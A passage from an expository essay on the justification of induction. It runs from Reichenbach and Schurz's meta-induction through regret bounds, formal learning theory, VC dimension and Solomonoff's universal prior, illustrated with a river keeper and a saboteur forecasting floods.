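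Briesen takes another objection more seriously. If there are no limits to find, someone who suspends judgement at least avoids false beliefs, and so does better than someone who uses induction. He thinks the only reply is that we need predictions to survive. This makes the vindication depend on a practical need, so it would not apply to a learner that could safely wait.

The objection he considers most serious is that some methods work where there is no limit. The usual example is a soothsayer, but the clerk who expects tonight to be like last night is also an example. Suppose the river rises for one night, does not rise for the next two, rises for four, does not rise for eight, and continues in this doubling pattern. The share of nights on which it rises swings between about one third and two thirds forever, so it has no limit. Yet the clerk, who starts predicting after the first night,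 is wrong only nine times in the first 1,023 nights.

Reichenbach answered that a successful method has a track record, and that its share of correct predictions tends to a limit. Here the clerk's share tends to 1, and estimates made by the straight rule would converge on that value. Briesen points out that this shows only that induction can identify a good forecaster, not that anyone should use induction on the river itself.

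### Meta-induction

Schurz developed the idea of judging forecasters by their records into a method he calls meta-induction. A meta-inductivist scores every prediction made by a pool of other methods and uses the scores to combine their next predictions.

Copying whichever method was right last time doesn't work. Briesen describes two methods that always contradict each other and alternate in being right. Each is right half the time, but a person who copies the latest winner is always wrong. Schurz avoids this by taking a weighted average of the methods' forecasts. A method's weight is the amount by which its success rate exceeds the meta-inductivist's own, and methods with a lower success rate than the meta-inductivist get no weight. Suppose the success rates so far are 0.6 for the meta-inductivist, 0.9 for the clerk, 0.7 for the engineer and 0.5 for an almanac. The clerk, engineer and almanac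 then get weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0. If the clerk now forecasts 1 and the engineer 0.2, the combined forecast is $(0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.2)/0.4 = 0.8$.

Computer scientists often use exponential weights instead. If method $i$ has a total loss of $L_i$, its weight is proportional to $e^{-\eta L_i}$, where $\eta$ sets how quickly a bad record tells against it. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, study prediction of this sort without any assumption about what produces the sequence. *MetaCURL* (2024) restates their bound for losses that lie between 0 and 1 and are convex, which means that the loss of an average forecast is never more than the average of the losses. The distance between the forecast and the digit is one such loss. With $N$ methods in the pool, regret against the best of them after $T$ rounds is at most

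$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{T\eta}{8}, \qquad \text{which is } \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}} \text{ when } \eta = \sqrt{\frac{8 \ln N}{T}}.$$

The proof tracks the total weight, $W = \sum_i e^{-\eta L_i}$. It starts at $N$, because no method has lost anything yet, and never falls below the best method's weight, $e^{-\eta L_{\text{best}}}$. So $\ln W$ can fall by at most $\ln N + \eta L_{\text{best}}$. But in a round where the meta-inductivist loses $\ell$, $\ln W$ falls by at least $\eta\ell - \eta^2/8$, by a standard inequality for bounded quantities. Summing this over $T$ rounds, comparing the total with the most that $\ln W$ can fall, and dividing by $\eta$ gives the bound. The meta-inductivist therefore can't keep losing heavily while some method in the pool does well, whatever the river does.

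For ten methods and 10,000 nights, the bound is about 107 in total, or 0.011 a night. Even with a million methods, it is only about 263. The best $\eta$ depends on $T$, but a learner who doesn't know $T$ in advance can lower $\eta$ as it goes. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves a bound of $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ for that case, which is about 152 for ten methods and 10,000 nights.

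This improves greatly on Reichenbach's argument, which gave no bound for any finite number of nights. The guarantee doesn't help much over a week or two, since the bound for ten methods over ten nights is 3.4. It also doesn't single out one rule. Halving $\eta$ in the example raises the bound only from 107 to 134, so a learner can be noticeably slower to abandon a failing method and still have a good guarantee.

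The guarantee also depends on being able to hedge. If a learner must predict either "rise" or "no rise", with nothing in between, the river might do the opposite every night. The learner would then always be wrong, even though one of the two fixed predictions, "always rise" or "always no rise", would be right at least half the time. Choosing at random with the right probabilities restores the guarantee on average, as long as the river's behavior doesn't depend on the choice. A guarantee on average is useful to someone who makes thousands of small decisions, but not to the saboteur, who has one keg of powder and must either blow up the dam or leave it standing.

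### From track records to science

Most scientific inference starts from events rather than from other people's predictions of them. Schurz connects it to meta-induction by comparing the track records of different methods. Science has a better record than soothsayers do, so a meta-inductivist will follow science. This appeal to experience isn't circular, because a mathematical argument has already justified the meta-inductive rule.

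Schurz's argument may justify less than he wants. Sterkenburg objects that science's good record gives the meta-inductivist a reason to adopt its next prediction, which isn't the same as a reason to adopt its method in general. *Crossing Levels* (Henderson 2023) also criticises the move from one level to the other. Briesen adds that scientists want general laws as well as predictions of the next event, and asks why they shouldn't switch to meta-induction if it is the method with the guarantee.

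His own alternative is to apply the straight rule to track records. A method counts as reliable if its share of correct predictions has a limit above 0.8. If a reliable method exists, the straight rule will find that limit in the long run, and if none exists, nobody can find one. This is simpler than Schurz's approach and avoids the soothsayer problem. But someone could add $1/n$ to a method's track record as easily as to the river's, so the problem of rival rules returns, along with the long wait for convergence.

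### Wolpert's critique and Schurz's reply

Wolpert, whose theorems show that all learners perform equally well on average, doesn't think meta-induction is an exception. Wolpert (2021) observes in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* that a rule for combining predictions is itself a rule for making predictions from past data. If we average over all possible records of 10,000 nights, the meta-inductivist loses 5,000, and so does every method in the pool.

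That is consistent with a regret of at most 107, though the two seem to conflict. Wolpert's explanation is that regret bounds compare two methods on the same record. If the pool of ten includes "always rise" and "always no rise", the meta-inductivist never trails "always rise" by more than 107, and on a record with no rises it finishes at least 9,893 ahead. The averages are still equal because the small deficits are common and the huge leads are rare.

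Wolpert argues that under the usual Bayesian decision theory this is no reason to prefer one method to another. He also constructs a counterexample to the claim that a good method succeeds whenever any method does. Cross-validation and anti-cross-validation choose between two predictors, one that predicts the more common outcome and one that predicts the rarer one. If the world contains only constant functions, anti-cross-validation is always wrong. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that it must then do better than a coin toss under some other prior. The two methods' errors add up to one in this set-up, so cross-validation does worse than a coin toss under that prior.

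Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that anti-cross-validation wins only because its rival has no access to it. The optimality theorem covers accessible methods, so if anti-cross-validation is added to the pool, the meta-inductivist will eventually do as well as it does wherever it does best. Schurz seems right about this, but the reply also shows how much the guarantee depends on which methods are in the pool. Meta-induction, like every other method, has an opposite that succeeds where it fails, and the pool will always leave out some method.

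Schurz also argues that Wolpert's fallback, averaging over all priors, amounts to assuming a uniform prior. For a single night, if every chance $p$ of a rise is equally probable, the expected chance is $\int_0^1 p\,dp = 1/2$, the same as for a fair coin. If the same unknown $p$ governed every night, averaging would lead to Laplace's rule, which does learn from past nights. But Wolpert averages over all priors on whole records, and by symmetry this gives each record the same probability, so Schurz's conclusion stands. He adds that a uniform prior gives probability zero to the set of endless records on which meta-induction beats inferior methods, although there are uncountably many of them and they are the ones on which intelligent prediction has a chance.

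They accept each other's mathematics but disagree about what counts as success. Someone who fully trusts a prior will minimise expected loss by conditioning on it, so a guarantee of never falling far behind the almanac adds nothing for them. People who don't trust any prior that much have good reason to want the guarantee.

### Learning whenever learning is possible

Learning theory has a more literal counterpart to Reichenbach's "if any method does". In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) reasons that anyone who takes on a task has already assumed it can be done, and he looks for learners that need no other assumption. He calls these learners optimistically universal.

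Suppose the keeper reads a rain gauge every evening, and an unknown rule determines from each reading whether the river will rise. A learner succeeds on a stream of readings if its share of mistakes shrinks to zero whatever the rule is. For some streams, a learner designed for that stream can succeed. Hanneke asks whether a single learner can succeed on every stream where at least one learner can.

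Whether there is a method that works if any method does depends on what the learner gets to see. If the learner trains on some examples and must then use a fixed predictor, no such method exists, at least for something like a rain gauge with a continuous scale. If it can keep adjusting to new readings, such a method exists, even if the learner isn't told what the river did after those readings. Hanneke left open the case where the learner finds out the answer after every prediction, and later offered $5,000 for a solution.

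Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, solved the problem for bounded losses and labels without noise, using a simple learner. It finds the most similar past reading and predicts the same outcome, but deletes each past reading after using it twice. Without this limit, the learner can fail on a learnable stream because a few misleading readings may be the nearest match again and again.

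Blanchard also proved that a stream is learnable exactly when, however the range of possible readings is divided into countably many regions, the number of regions the stream has visited grows more slowly than the number of nights. If the keeper has no rain gauge and sees only the date, each date can be its own region, so every night adds a new region and the condition fails. This is why the result doesn't conflict with Belot's theorems about bare sequences of digits. Hanneke proved that, with infinitely many possible readings, no statistical test can reliably tell a learnable stream from an unlearnable one, so the optimist has to assume that the stream is learnable.

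Knowing more about the rule can make a universal learner impossible. Hanneke and Wang (2025), in *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes*, consider threshold rules, in which the river rises exactly when the rain reaches some unknown level. Every stream then has a learner that succeeds on it, but no single learner succeeds on them all. For any learner, there is a stream whose readings keep falling in the range where the level might still be, so the learner keeps being wrong about half the time. Someone who knew the stream in advance could work out the point the readings were converging on. When the rule is unrestricted, no learner succeeds on streams like this one, so a universal learner doesn't have to either.

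The answer also changes when a learner must act and sees only the result of the action it chose. *Contextual Bandits and Optimistically Universal Learning* (2023) proves that an optimistically universal learner exists if rewards are bounded and the rule that produces them stays the same. *Adversarial Rewards in Universal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet, 2023) proves that in general none exists if that rule can change. Suppose one sluice setting is safe and the other is a gamble. If conditions are always new, the keeper must mostly stay with the safe setting. If the same conditions will return many times, the keeper should test the gamble in each of them. The keeper can't tell early enough which case applies, so no single policy works in both.

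Even where universal learners exist, they aren't unique. Blanchard's learner works with any fixed cap of two or more uses. Two learners with different caps may remember different readings and make different predictions along the way, as long as both make mistakes ever more rarely.

### Same norm, different pools

Anyone who wants low regret against the forecasters they can hear, whatever the river does, has to take those forecasters into account. If a learner ignores them, there is some possible record on which the river does each night whatever the learner thought less likely, and a forecaster may happen to predict every digit. The learner then loses at least half a point a night while the forecaster loses nothing. So everyone who accepts this success criterion must also accept a norm of letting other people's track records influence their predictions. They can still differ about what else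 to believe and exactly how fast to change their minds.

It also doesn't make two people agree. Suppose the river rises every other night. The keeper's pool contains two methods, "always rise" and the clerk's "same as last night". The saboteur's pool contains those two and "the opposite of last night". After a few hundred nights, the keeper forecasts a rise nearly every time, because "always rise" is right half the time, the best record in the keeper's pool. The saboteur is almost never wrong. Although both follow the same norm correctly, their forecasts contradict each other every second night.

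If the keeper gained access to the third method, the keeper would soon come to follow it because of its record. If some method in a pool is nearly always right, two meta-inductivists who share that pool will also be right on nearly all nights, and so will nearly always agree. If the river behaves like a fair coin, they may disagree even with the same pool, because "always rise" and "always no rise" both lose about half a point a night under the absolute loss. Solomonoff's mixture, which pools all computable predictors, is one attempt to include every method.

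People may also disagree about the records themselves. Pitts (2023), in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction*, accepts that Schurz has largely solved the short-run problem, but points out that a meta-inductivist needs a known history to work from, and that it can be hard to settle which history is known. The keeper and the saboteur share a gauge, but they need not share their forecasters. A saboteur who has found a method that is never wrong has a strong reason to hide it.

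## What must a learner do if it is to find the truth reliably?

A learner who copies the best available forecasters may predict the river well and still be unable to answer a general question, such as whether it will rise every night forever. Formal learning theory is about settling such questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) presents it as means-ends analysis, not as a search for one universal method. You fix a list of possible answers, the sequences of observations that might occur, and a success criterion. Then you work out whether any method meets the criterion, and what all the successful methods have in common. Whatever they share is a norm for everyone with the same question, assumptions and criterion.

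### Settling on the right answer

The basic criterion is identification in the limit, which goes back to work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s. A learner identifies the truth in the limit if, on every sequence of data its assumptions allow, it eventually gives the right answer and never departs from it afterwards. It need not know when it has reached that point.

Suppose a learner must find out whether a river will rise every night, and any sequence of rises and failures is possible. A bold learner says yes until the river fails to rise, and no from then on. If the river always rises, this learner is right from the start, and otherwise it is right from the first failure. A sceptic who never goes beyond the data answers only after a failure, so if the river always rises, the sceptic never answers. The sceptic's method therefore fails in one possible case, and showing this doesn't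 require assuming that nature is uniform. Any learner that finds the truth in every possible case must at some point in an unbroken run of rises conclude that the river will always rise, although the run doesn't prove it.

The bold learner succeeds on every possible sequence without contradicting Belot's theorems, because answering one yes-or-no question is easier than predicting every digit.

The philosopher Kevin Kelly classifies hypotheses by what finite data can establish about them. A hypothesis is verifiable if, whenever it is true, the data will eventually rule out every alternative. It is refutable if, whenever it is false, the data will eventually rule it out. It is decidable in the limit if some learner can eventually settle on the right verdict about it, even if the learner is never certain.

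| Hypothesis | What might happen | Verifiable | Refutable | Decidable in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The river rises on night 5 | Anything | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It fails to rise at least once | Anything | Yes | No | Yes |
| It rises every night | Anything | No | Yes | Yes |
| It fails to rise only finitely often | Either the failures or the rises eventually stop | No | No | Yes |
| It fails to rise only finitely often | Anything | No | No | No |

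The clerk's habit of going by last night's result works in the fourth row. If the learner says "the failures will stop" after every rise and "the rises will stop" after every failure, it will settle on the truth once the exceptions run out. A learner that follows a simple version of Karl Popper's advice, keeping a hypothesis until the data contradict it, may keep a false one forever, because no finite record contradicts either hypothesis.

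In the last row, no method works. The river could rise every night until the learner says the failures will stop, then fail every night until the learner says they won't, and so on. The learner would either settle on the wrong answer or never settle.

A general theorem explains the last column. Some learner can identify the right answer from a list exactly when each answer amounts to a series of refutable claims joined by "or". "The failures will stop" qualifies because it means that there are no failures, or at most one, or at most two, and so on. "The failures will never stop" doesn't qualify unless the learner can assume something more, such as that the rises will stop if the failures don't. Whether a reliable method exists can therefore depend on what the learner assumes.

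### From the long run to tonight

Identification in the limit has the same weakness as Reichenbach's argument, because a saboteur who answers no for the first million nights and then copies the bold learner also identifies the truth in the limit. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, traces this complaint to Rudolf Carnap and describes a reply that began with Putnam, which is that a learner should aim for the highest criterion any learner could meet on the given problem, and not settle for a lower one just because it is achievable.

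Ideally, the learner would meet a deadline, meaning that it would be right from some night $n$ onwards, with the same $n$ in every possible world. No learner can guarantee this for the river, because after $n$ rises the river may or may not rise again. Identification in the limit lets $n$ vary from world to world. Lin adds a requirement of intermediate strength, which he calls stability, that the learner never give up the right answer once it has it.

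Stability rules out the saboteur's method. Suppose a learner says "no" after some unbroken run of rises. If the rises continue, it must eventually switch to "yes", or it would be wrong forever in the world where the river always rises. But the river might fail to rise after that switch, in which case the learner has abandoned the right answer. So a learner that meets both requirements never says "no" during an unbroken run. It can withhold judgement for any length of time before saying "yes", but must then keep saying "yes" while the run lasts. Two such learners can commit at different times, but they never contradict each other.

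Requiring fast convergence can also constrain how a learner behaves in the short run. In *Essays on Learning and Induction*, Nielsen (2019) describes a result, proved with Eric Wofsey, that methods that converge as fast as possible to the limiting frequencies Reichenbach studied must also satisfy dynamic coherence, a short-run requirement.

### Green, grue and changes of mind

Schulte's *Means-Ends Epistemology* (2001) applies this kind of reasoning to Goodman's riddle. The hypotheses include "all emeralds are green" and, for every number $t$, grue($t$), under which the emeralds before the $t$-th are green and the rest are blue. One of them is true, and nobody rules any out as unnatural.

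A learner following the natural rule conjectures "all green" until it sees a blue emerald, then switches to the grue hypothesis that fits. We can compare it with a learner that starts with grue(3), in a world where the eighth emerald is the first blue one.

| Emeralds seen | Natural rule | Learner who starts with grue(3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | All green | grue(3) |
| 2 green | All green | grue(3) |
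| 3 green | All green | All green (first change) |
| 7 green | All green | All green |
| 7 green, 1 blue | grue(8) (first change) | grue(8) (second change) |

The natural rule needs at most one change of mind, because the first blue emerald settles which hypothesis is true. Any reliable learner who projects a grue hypothesis on a sample of green emeralds may need two. If the emeralds stay green past the critical time, the learner must eventually switch to "all green", and a later blue emerald could then force a second change.

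A learner could also keep to one change by waiting before it gives any answer. Schulte excludes this by requiring that no other reliable method converge at least as soon on every sequence and sooner on some. The natural rule is the only reliable method that meets this speed requirement and has the lowest worst-case number of changes.

### The list matters, not the words

Someone who speaks of grue and bleen instead of green and blue gets the same result, because the argument uses only facts about which observations rule out which hypotheses, and translating between the two vocabularies doesn't change those facts. "All green" is special because no finite sample can establish it, whereas the first blue emerald establishes grue($t$) by ruling out every other hypothesis on the list.

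But this asymmetry depends on which other hypotheses are on the list. If the list contains only "all green" and grue(1,000), a learner never has to change its mind if it waits for the thousandth emerald, but it risks one change if it answers sooner, whichever hypothesis it picks. Speed and steadiness now conflict, so Schulte's criteria no longer favour "all green".

A different list can reverse the result. The saboteur writes *a* for a rise and *b* for no rise before night 1,000, and swaps the letters from that night on. Suppose the keeper's list contains "1 forever" and every hypothesis of the form "1 until some night, then 0 forever", while the saboteur's contains "*a* forever" and every hypothesis of the form "*a* until some night, then *b* forever". These lists are not translations of each other, because the saboteur's includes sequences in which the river stops rising on night 1,000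 and starts again later, and the keeper's doesn't.

With the saboteur's list, the way to guarantee at most one change of mind is to say "*a* forever" until a *b* appears. If the saboteur starts with "the river will always rise" instead, the river may stop rising on night 1,000, forcing a switch to "*a* forever", and then start again, forcing a second switch. So after 999 rises the keeper expects another rise and the saboteur expects none, though both have followed the same norm correctly. Someone who took both lists seriously would have to withhold judgement through all 999 rises to be sure of changing their mind at most once.

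The mathematics gives no reason to prefer one list of live possibilities over the other. Such a list is itself an inductive bias, and the shared norm applies only to the possibilities it includes.

### The Ockham efficiency theorem

Kelly has turned this pattern into a general defence of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer simpler theories. Suppose the keeper assumes that the river will fail to rise only a finite number of times, and wants to know how many. The simplest answer is the number of failures so far. If the true number is $k$, a learner that always gives this answer changes its mind $k$ times. No reliable learner can guarantee fewer changes, since each new failure might come only after the learner has settled on the current count. A learner that starts by guessing two may have to drop to zero when no failures come, and then go through all $k$ changes, so its worst case is at least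 $k+1$.

In *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson state the general result that scientists who follow Ockham's razor retract their opinions less often, and sooner, than those who don't. The theorem doesn't assume that the truth is simple. Kelly compares following the razor to taking a straight highway, and other methods to back roads that lead to the same town with more turns.

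"Simple" has a technical meaning here, and again depends on the list. In one version, you cross off every hypothesis that some finite record could establish. Then you cross off every hypothesis that some finite record could establish if the remaining ones were the only possibilities, and repeat until none are left. The later a hypothesis is crossed off, the simpler it is. All the grue hypotheses are crossed off in the first round and "all green" in the second. If the river can fail at most five times, "exactly five failures" goes first and "no failures" last.

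A theory that is simpler in this sense can have more laws or posit more things. Schulte has applied the method to particle physics, where the learner must find conservation laws that allow every observed reaction. Here a theory is simpler if it has more independent laws, because it then forbids more reactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that on the known data, this method makes exactly the same predictions as the conservation laws of charge, baryon number and the lepton numbers in the Standard Model. The method sometimes has to posit particles that nobody has seen.

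The theorem establishes an efficient route to the truth, but a learner may need something else. *Kelly on Ockham’s Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency* (2022) objects that Kelly's argument gives us no reason to believe simple theories' claims about the world, and so no reason to use them for practical predictions. This is a serious limitation for the keeper, who has to decide about the sluices tonight. The keeper can know that the current theory is a stage on the shortest route to the truth without knowing how likely its prediction for tomorrow is to be right.

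One practical reason to avoid changes of mind, which Thomas Kuhn pointed to, is that scientists must retrain when they abandon a theory. A machine that could revise its theories without effort wouldn't have this problem. In any case, Lin (2022) argues in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth* that only giving up a truth should count against a learner, because giving up a falsehood is a good thing.

If Lin is right, Schulte's argument for green no longer works, because a learner who moves from grue(3) to grue(7) to "all green" has given up two falsehoods and no truths. The prohibition on counterinduction still holds for the simpler question of whether all emeralds are green, because a learner who says no and later yes may have given up a truth. The possible worlds are the same in both cases, so changing the question is enough to change which conjectures are permissible. Learners with different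 interests may well ask different questions about the same emeralds.

### Ravens that nobody sees

These results assume that a counterexample would eventually be observed. Lin drops that assumption and considers whether all ravens are black, including those that nobody ever observes. A world with one white raven that is never observed can produce the same observations forever as a world where every raven is black, so no learner can be right in both.

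Lin again looks for the best that a learner can do. He requires stability, and that no other learner succeeds in all the same worlds and more. Finally, for each answer, the worlds where the answer is true but the learner fails to find it must form a negligible set. Roughly, this means that however much data you have seen, some possible further data would rule out every world in the set. Among worlds that contain a non-black raven, those where none is ever seen are negligible, because one might turn up at any time. But worlds where all ravens are black never produce a counterexample, so a learner who answered no to "Are all ravens black?" until it saw one would fail in all of them.

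Lin proves that a learner can meet all three requirements. Any learner that meets them says "no" only after seeing a non-black raven, and eventually settles on "yes" if none appears.

Lin warns that we can't simply ignore negligible sets, because each possible world is negligible by itself, including the actual one. A negligible set can also be highly probable, as Belot's meagre sets can. The argument therefore needs the premise that succeeding almost everywhere, in the topological sense, is a higher ideal than the alternatives. Someone who is fairly sure that there is a hidden white raven has little reason to accept that premise.

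If two worlds yield the same observations, a Bayesian's relative odds between them never change, so the prior alone determines those odds. On the usual Bayesian view, any odds are permissible. Lin proposes that the prior should meet the same three requirements, in a version for probabilities. A Bayesian with such a prior never gives "not all ravens are black" a probability above one half before seeing a counterexample. If none turns up, the probability of "all ravens are black" approaches one. This restriction on priors comes from a success criterion rather than a rule of coherence.

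Reliable learners don't have to be Bayesians. John Earman conjectured that whenever some method is reliable for a problem, some Bayesian method is too. Cory Juhl proved this for problems with only two kinds of observation, so in those problems, at least, an ideal learner loses no reliability by conditioning. But Bayesian learners must reject a hypothesis as soon as the data contradict it. Kelly and Schulte showed that learners who meet this requirement can't reliably assess certain hypotheses, even if they can compute far more than any computer could. A learner who can't immediately see the contradiction may do better to wait for more data.

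### Learning from samples

If the river rises with a fixed chance each night, and that chance is neither 0 nor 1, any finite record is possible. A learner therefore can't rely on refutation, because no record refutes "the chance is one half". Statisticians ask instead that the probability of giving the right answer approach one as the sample grows. Even then, more data can temporarily lower that probability. A test might have a 90% chance of recognising an effective vaccine with 1,000 patients and only an 80% chance with 1,500. Common statistical methods are liable to such reversals, although Konstantin Genin has shown that in many situations we can limit their size.

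Machine learning theorists often want something closer to a deadline. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, explains when they can have it. Suppose a learner sees labelled examples, drawn independently from one unknown source, and picks a rule $\hat h$ from a class $H$. Let $L(h)$ be the probability that the rule $h$ mislabels a new case. The class is learnable if, for any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, some sample size guarantees that

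$$\Pr\left[L(\hat h) \le \min_{h \in H} L(h) + \varepsilon\right] \ge 1 - \delta,$$

whatever the source is. A class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

A class of rules *shatters* a set of cases if, for every way of labelling the cases yes or no, some rule in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, the rules that predict a river will rise when rainfall exceeds some threshold shatter any single reading, since the threshold may lie above or below it. They can't shatter two different readings, because no threshold predicts a rise after the lower one and no rise after the higher one. So the VC dimension of this class is 1. The class of rules that predict a rise only when rainfall is between two levels has VC dimension 2.

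If a class shatters sets of every size, no sample is large enough to guarantee reliable learning. For any sample size, we can choose a shattered set twice as large and apply the textbook no-free-lunch proof. Because the learner's class shatters that set, it also contains the rival rule that makes no mistakes.

For a class with finite dimension $d$, the required sample size is proportional, up to constant factors, to

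$$\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the keeper wants to be 95% sure of coming within $\varepsilon = 0.1$ of the best rule, the formula gives $(1 + 3.0)/0.01$, or about 400 examples, for thresholds. It gives about 1,300 for a class of dimension 10 and about 10,300 for dimension 100. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies each figure by four.

These figures are the basis of what Sterkenburg calls the core argument for Occam's razor. A class with a lower VC dimension has a better guarantee, so a learner that wants the guarantee has a reason to express its prior knowledge as a simple class, as far as it can. But the learner's total error is the error of the best rule in the class plus the extra error from failing to find that rule, and the theorem limits only the extra error. For example, a class with only one rule has dimension 0 and a perfect guarantee of finding its best rule, but that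 rule may be terrible. Sterkenburg therefore treats prior knowledge as a check on the push towards simplicity. Structural risk minimisation automates the compromise by weighing each class's fit to the data against its dimension, but somebody still has to supply the ranked list of classes.

The argument also favours simple classes of rules rather than simple individual rules. Judea Pearl observed in 1978 that an arbitrary class with the same number of hypotheses would give the same result. The contrived family of cubics that predicted $f(0)=9$ is such a class. VC dimension is also different from the number of adjustable parameters. The sine curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have only one parameter, $\alpha$, but their VC dimension is infinite because you can choose $\alpha$ to fit arbitrarily large sets of labels.

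Any two learners that require this kind of guarantee must therefore use classes of finite dimension, but they need not use the same class. The keeper might use thresholds on rainfall, and the saboteur might use thresholds on temperature. Each would come close to the best rule in its own class, but they could still disagree on many nights.

Capable learners may not need a useful guarantee of this kind. Sterkenburg acknowledges that the theory seems unable to explain why deep neural networks do so well on new cases.

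Kelly rejects the whole approach as an account of Ockham's razor because it concerns passive prediction, whereas scientists want true theories to act on, and their actions can change the source of the data. The keeper and the saboteur avoid this difficulty only because their gauge is upstream of the dam. If it were downstream, every decision about the sluices would change the readings, and a rule that had done well on past samples might fail as soon as the keeper acted on it.

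## Is there one ideal prior that powerful learners would approach?

The norms that reliable learners must share depend on which possibilities they consider, and two learners may start with different ones. An obvious remedy is for both to consider every possibility. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed that a learner should consider every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and give more weight to shorter programs. He later called this a gold standard for induction. If he is right, the keeper and the saboteur would approach the same prior as their computing power grew, whatever they wanted from the river.

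### A mixture of every program

A predictor is computable if some program can work out its probabilities for any record. Programs are finite strings of 0s and 1s, so the computable predictors can be numbered $\nu_1, \nu_2, \nu_3$ and so on. Give each a weight $w_i$ above zero, with the weights adding up to no more than one, and let $\nu_i(x)$ be the probability that predictor $i$ gives in advance to the record $x$. The mixture is

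$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x),$$

and its probability for a rise tonight is $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$, where $x1$ is the record so far followed by a rise.

The mixture is a Bayesian learner with the weights as its prior, so the limit on the keeper's regret applies here too. Predictor $i$ can never get more than $\log_2(1/w_i)$ bits ahead of the mixture. For example, a predictor with a weight of 1/1024 can gain at most 10 bits, however many nights pass. The limit holds because $\xi(x) \ge w_i\,\nu_i(x)$ for every record $x$, a property called dominance.

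Sterkenburg shows that the mixture is reliable if a computable process, with or without an element of chance, produces the river's behaviour. The mixture is also optimal among computable predictors whatever nature is like, even if it isn't computable. This optimality only requires that the forecasters be computable, which is plausible for any forecaster we could build. The argument looks like Reichenbach's vindication with a much better method in place of the straight rule.

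### Putnam's sequence

No program can compute the mixture. In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued, against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern.

For any computable predictor of whether a river will rise each night, we can construct a sequence that it predicts badly. In this sequence, the river rises on nights when the predictor gives a rise a probability below one half, and doesn't rise on other nights. The sequence is computable, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and doing the opposite. The predictor never gives more than one half to what happens, so it loses at least one bit every night. A rival predictor that assigns probability one to this sequence loses nothing, so the first predictor's regret grows without bound.

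The sequence can be simple. The keeper, who gives equal weight to "steady" and "coin", starts with a probability of 0.75 for a rise, so under the recipe the river doesn't rise. That refutes "steady", and the keeper gives a rise a probability of one half from then on. The recipe then keeps the river from ever rising, and the keeper never notices the pattern. The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule alternates forever between no rise and rise, starting with no rise.

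The keeper could add "the river never rises" as a third hypothesis and give each a weight of 1/3. The recipe then produces a river that rises on the second night and never again, and the keeper is again stuck at one half. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the rival that defeats a computable predictor takes only about as long to run as the predictor. Adding such rivals one after another makes the mixture much slower, and each new mixture still has a rival that defeats it.

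### Programs that may never answer

Around 1970, the mathematician Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's idea rigorous in a form that seems to avoid Putnam's argument. No program can list exactly the predictors that always give an answer, because no program can determine in general whether another will get stuck. Levin's version therefore also includes programs that get stuck, since a program can list all programs.

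Let $M(x)$ be the probability that a universal machine, one that can imitate every other machine, produces output beginning with $x$ when its program is chosen by fair coin flips. Any particular ten-bit program comes up with probability 1/1024, and shorter programs are more likely, so they get more weight. Some programs print a few digits and then run forever without printing more, so $M(x0)$ and $M(x1)$ may add up to less than $M(x)$. A function that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure. $M$ is also "semi-computable", because we can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running more programs for longer. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states the dominance result that $M(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(\rho)}\rho(x)$ for every semi-computable semimeasure $\rho$, where $K(\rho)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\rho$. Unlike the mixture of computable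 predictors, $M$ belongs to the class it dominates.

Sterkenburg shows that this escape fails for forecasts. A forecast is the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$, and when we can only approximate two numbers from below, their ratio may rise or fall as the approximations improve. Suppose that a program could still approximate the forecasts from below. Let the river rise until the program's approximation of the forecast for another rise passes one half. This must happen, because "always rises" is a computable sequence and $M$ learns all of those. Then let the river fail to rise once, let it rise again until the approximation passes one half, and keep repeating this. The resulting sequence would also be computable, yet infinitely often $M$ would give a rise a probability above one half just before the river failed to rise, which contradicts its reliability.

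A program can still approximate the right forecast in a weaker sense, by producing a series of guesses that eventually settles on it. But the guesses may get worse before they get better, and nobody can tell when they have settled. The keeper has to decide about the sluices tonight, and so must stop at some guess. If the keeper's rule for stopping is computable, the resulting predictor is too, and it fails on Putnam's sequence. Widening the class again, to everything a program can approximate in this weaker sense, doesn't help, because the same argument applies at the next level.

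If the ideal predictor need not be usable, then, as Sterkenburg says, the plain mixture over computable predictors would be enough, and semimeasures would be unnecessary. He concludes that there is no universal prediction method. An unreachable ideal might still be worth approximating if there were only one such ideal.

### Which machine?

There are infinitely many universal machines, and a program that is short on one may be long on another. Suppose that on the keeper's machine "the river always rises" takes 5 bits and "it rises until night 1,000 and then stops" takes 20, while on the saboteur's machine, which works in *a*s and *b*s, the lengths are swapped. Counting only these two hypotheses, the keeper favours a rise on night 1,000 by $2^{15}$ to 1, and the saboteur favours no rise by the same odds. The first 999 rises fit both hypotheses equally well, so they don't shift these odds.

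The standard reply is the invariance theorem. Each machine can imitate the other using a fixed translating program, so switching machines changes the total log loss by no more than that program's length. Here, whoever is wrong on night 1,000 loses about 15 bits, and then the two agree. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* adds that for reasonable machines the translating program is of reasonable size. Fifteen bits is very little over a lifetime of forecasts, but if the valley floods on night 1,000, a wrong forecast that night could still do serious harm.

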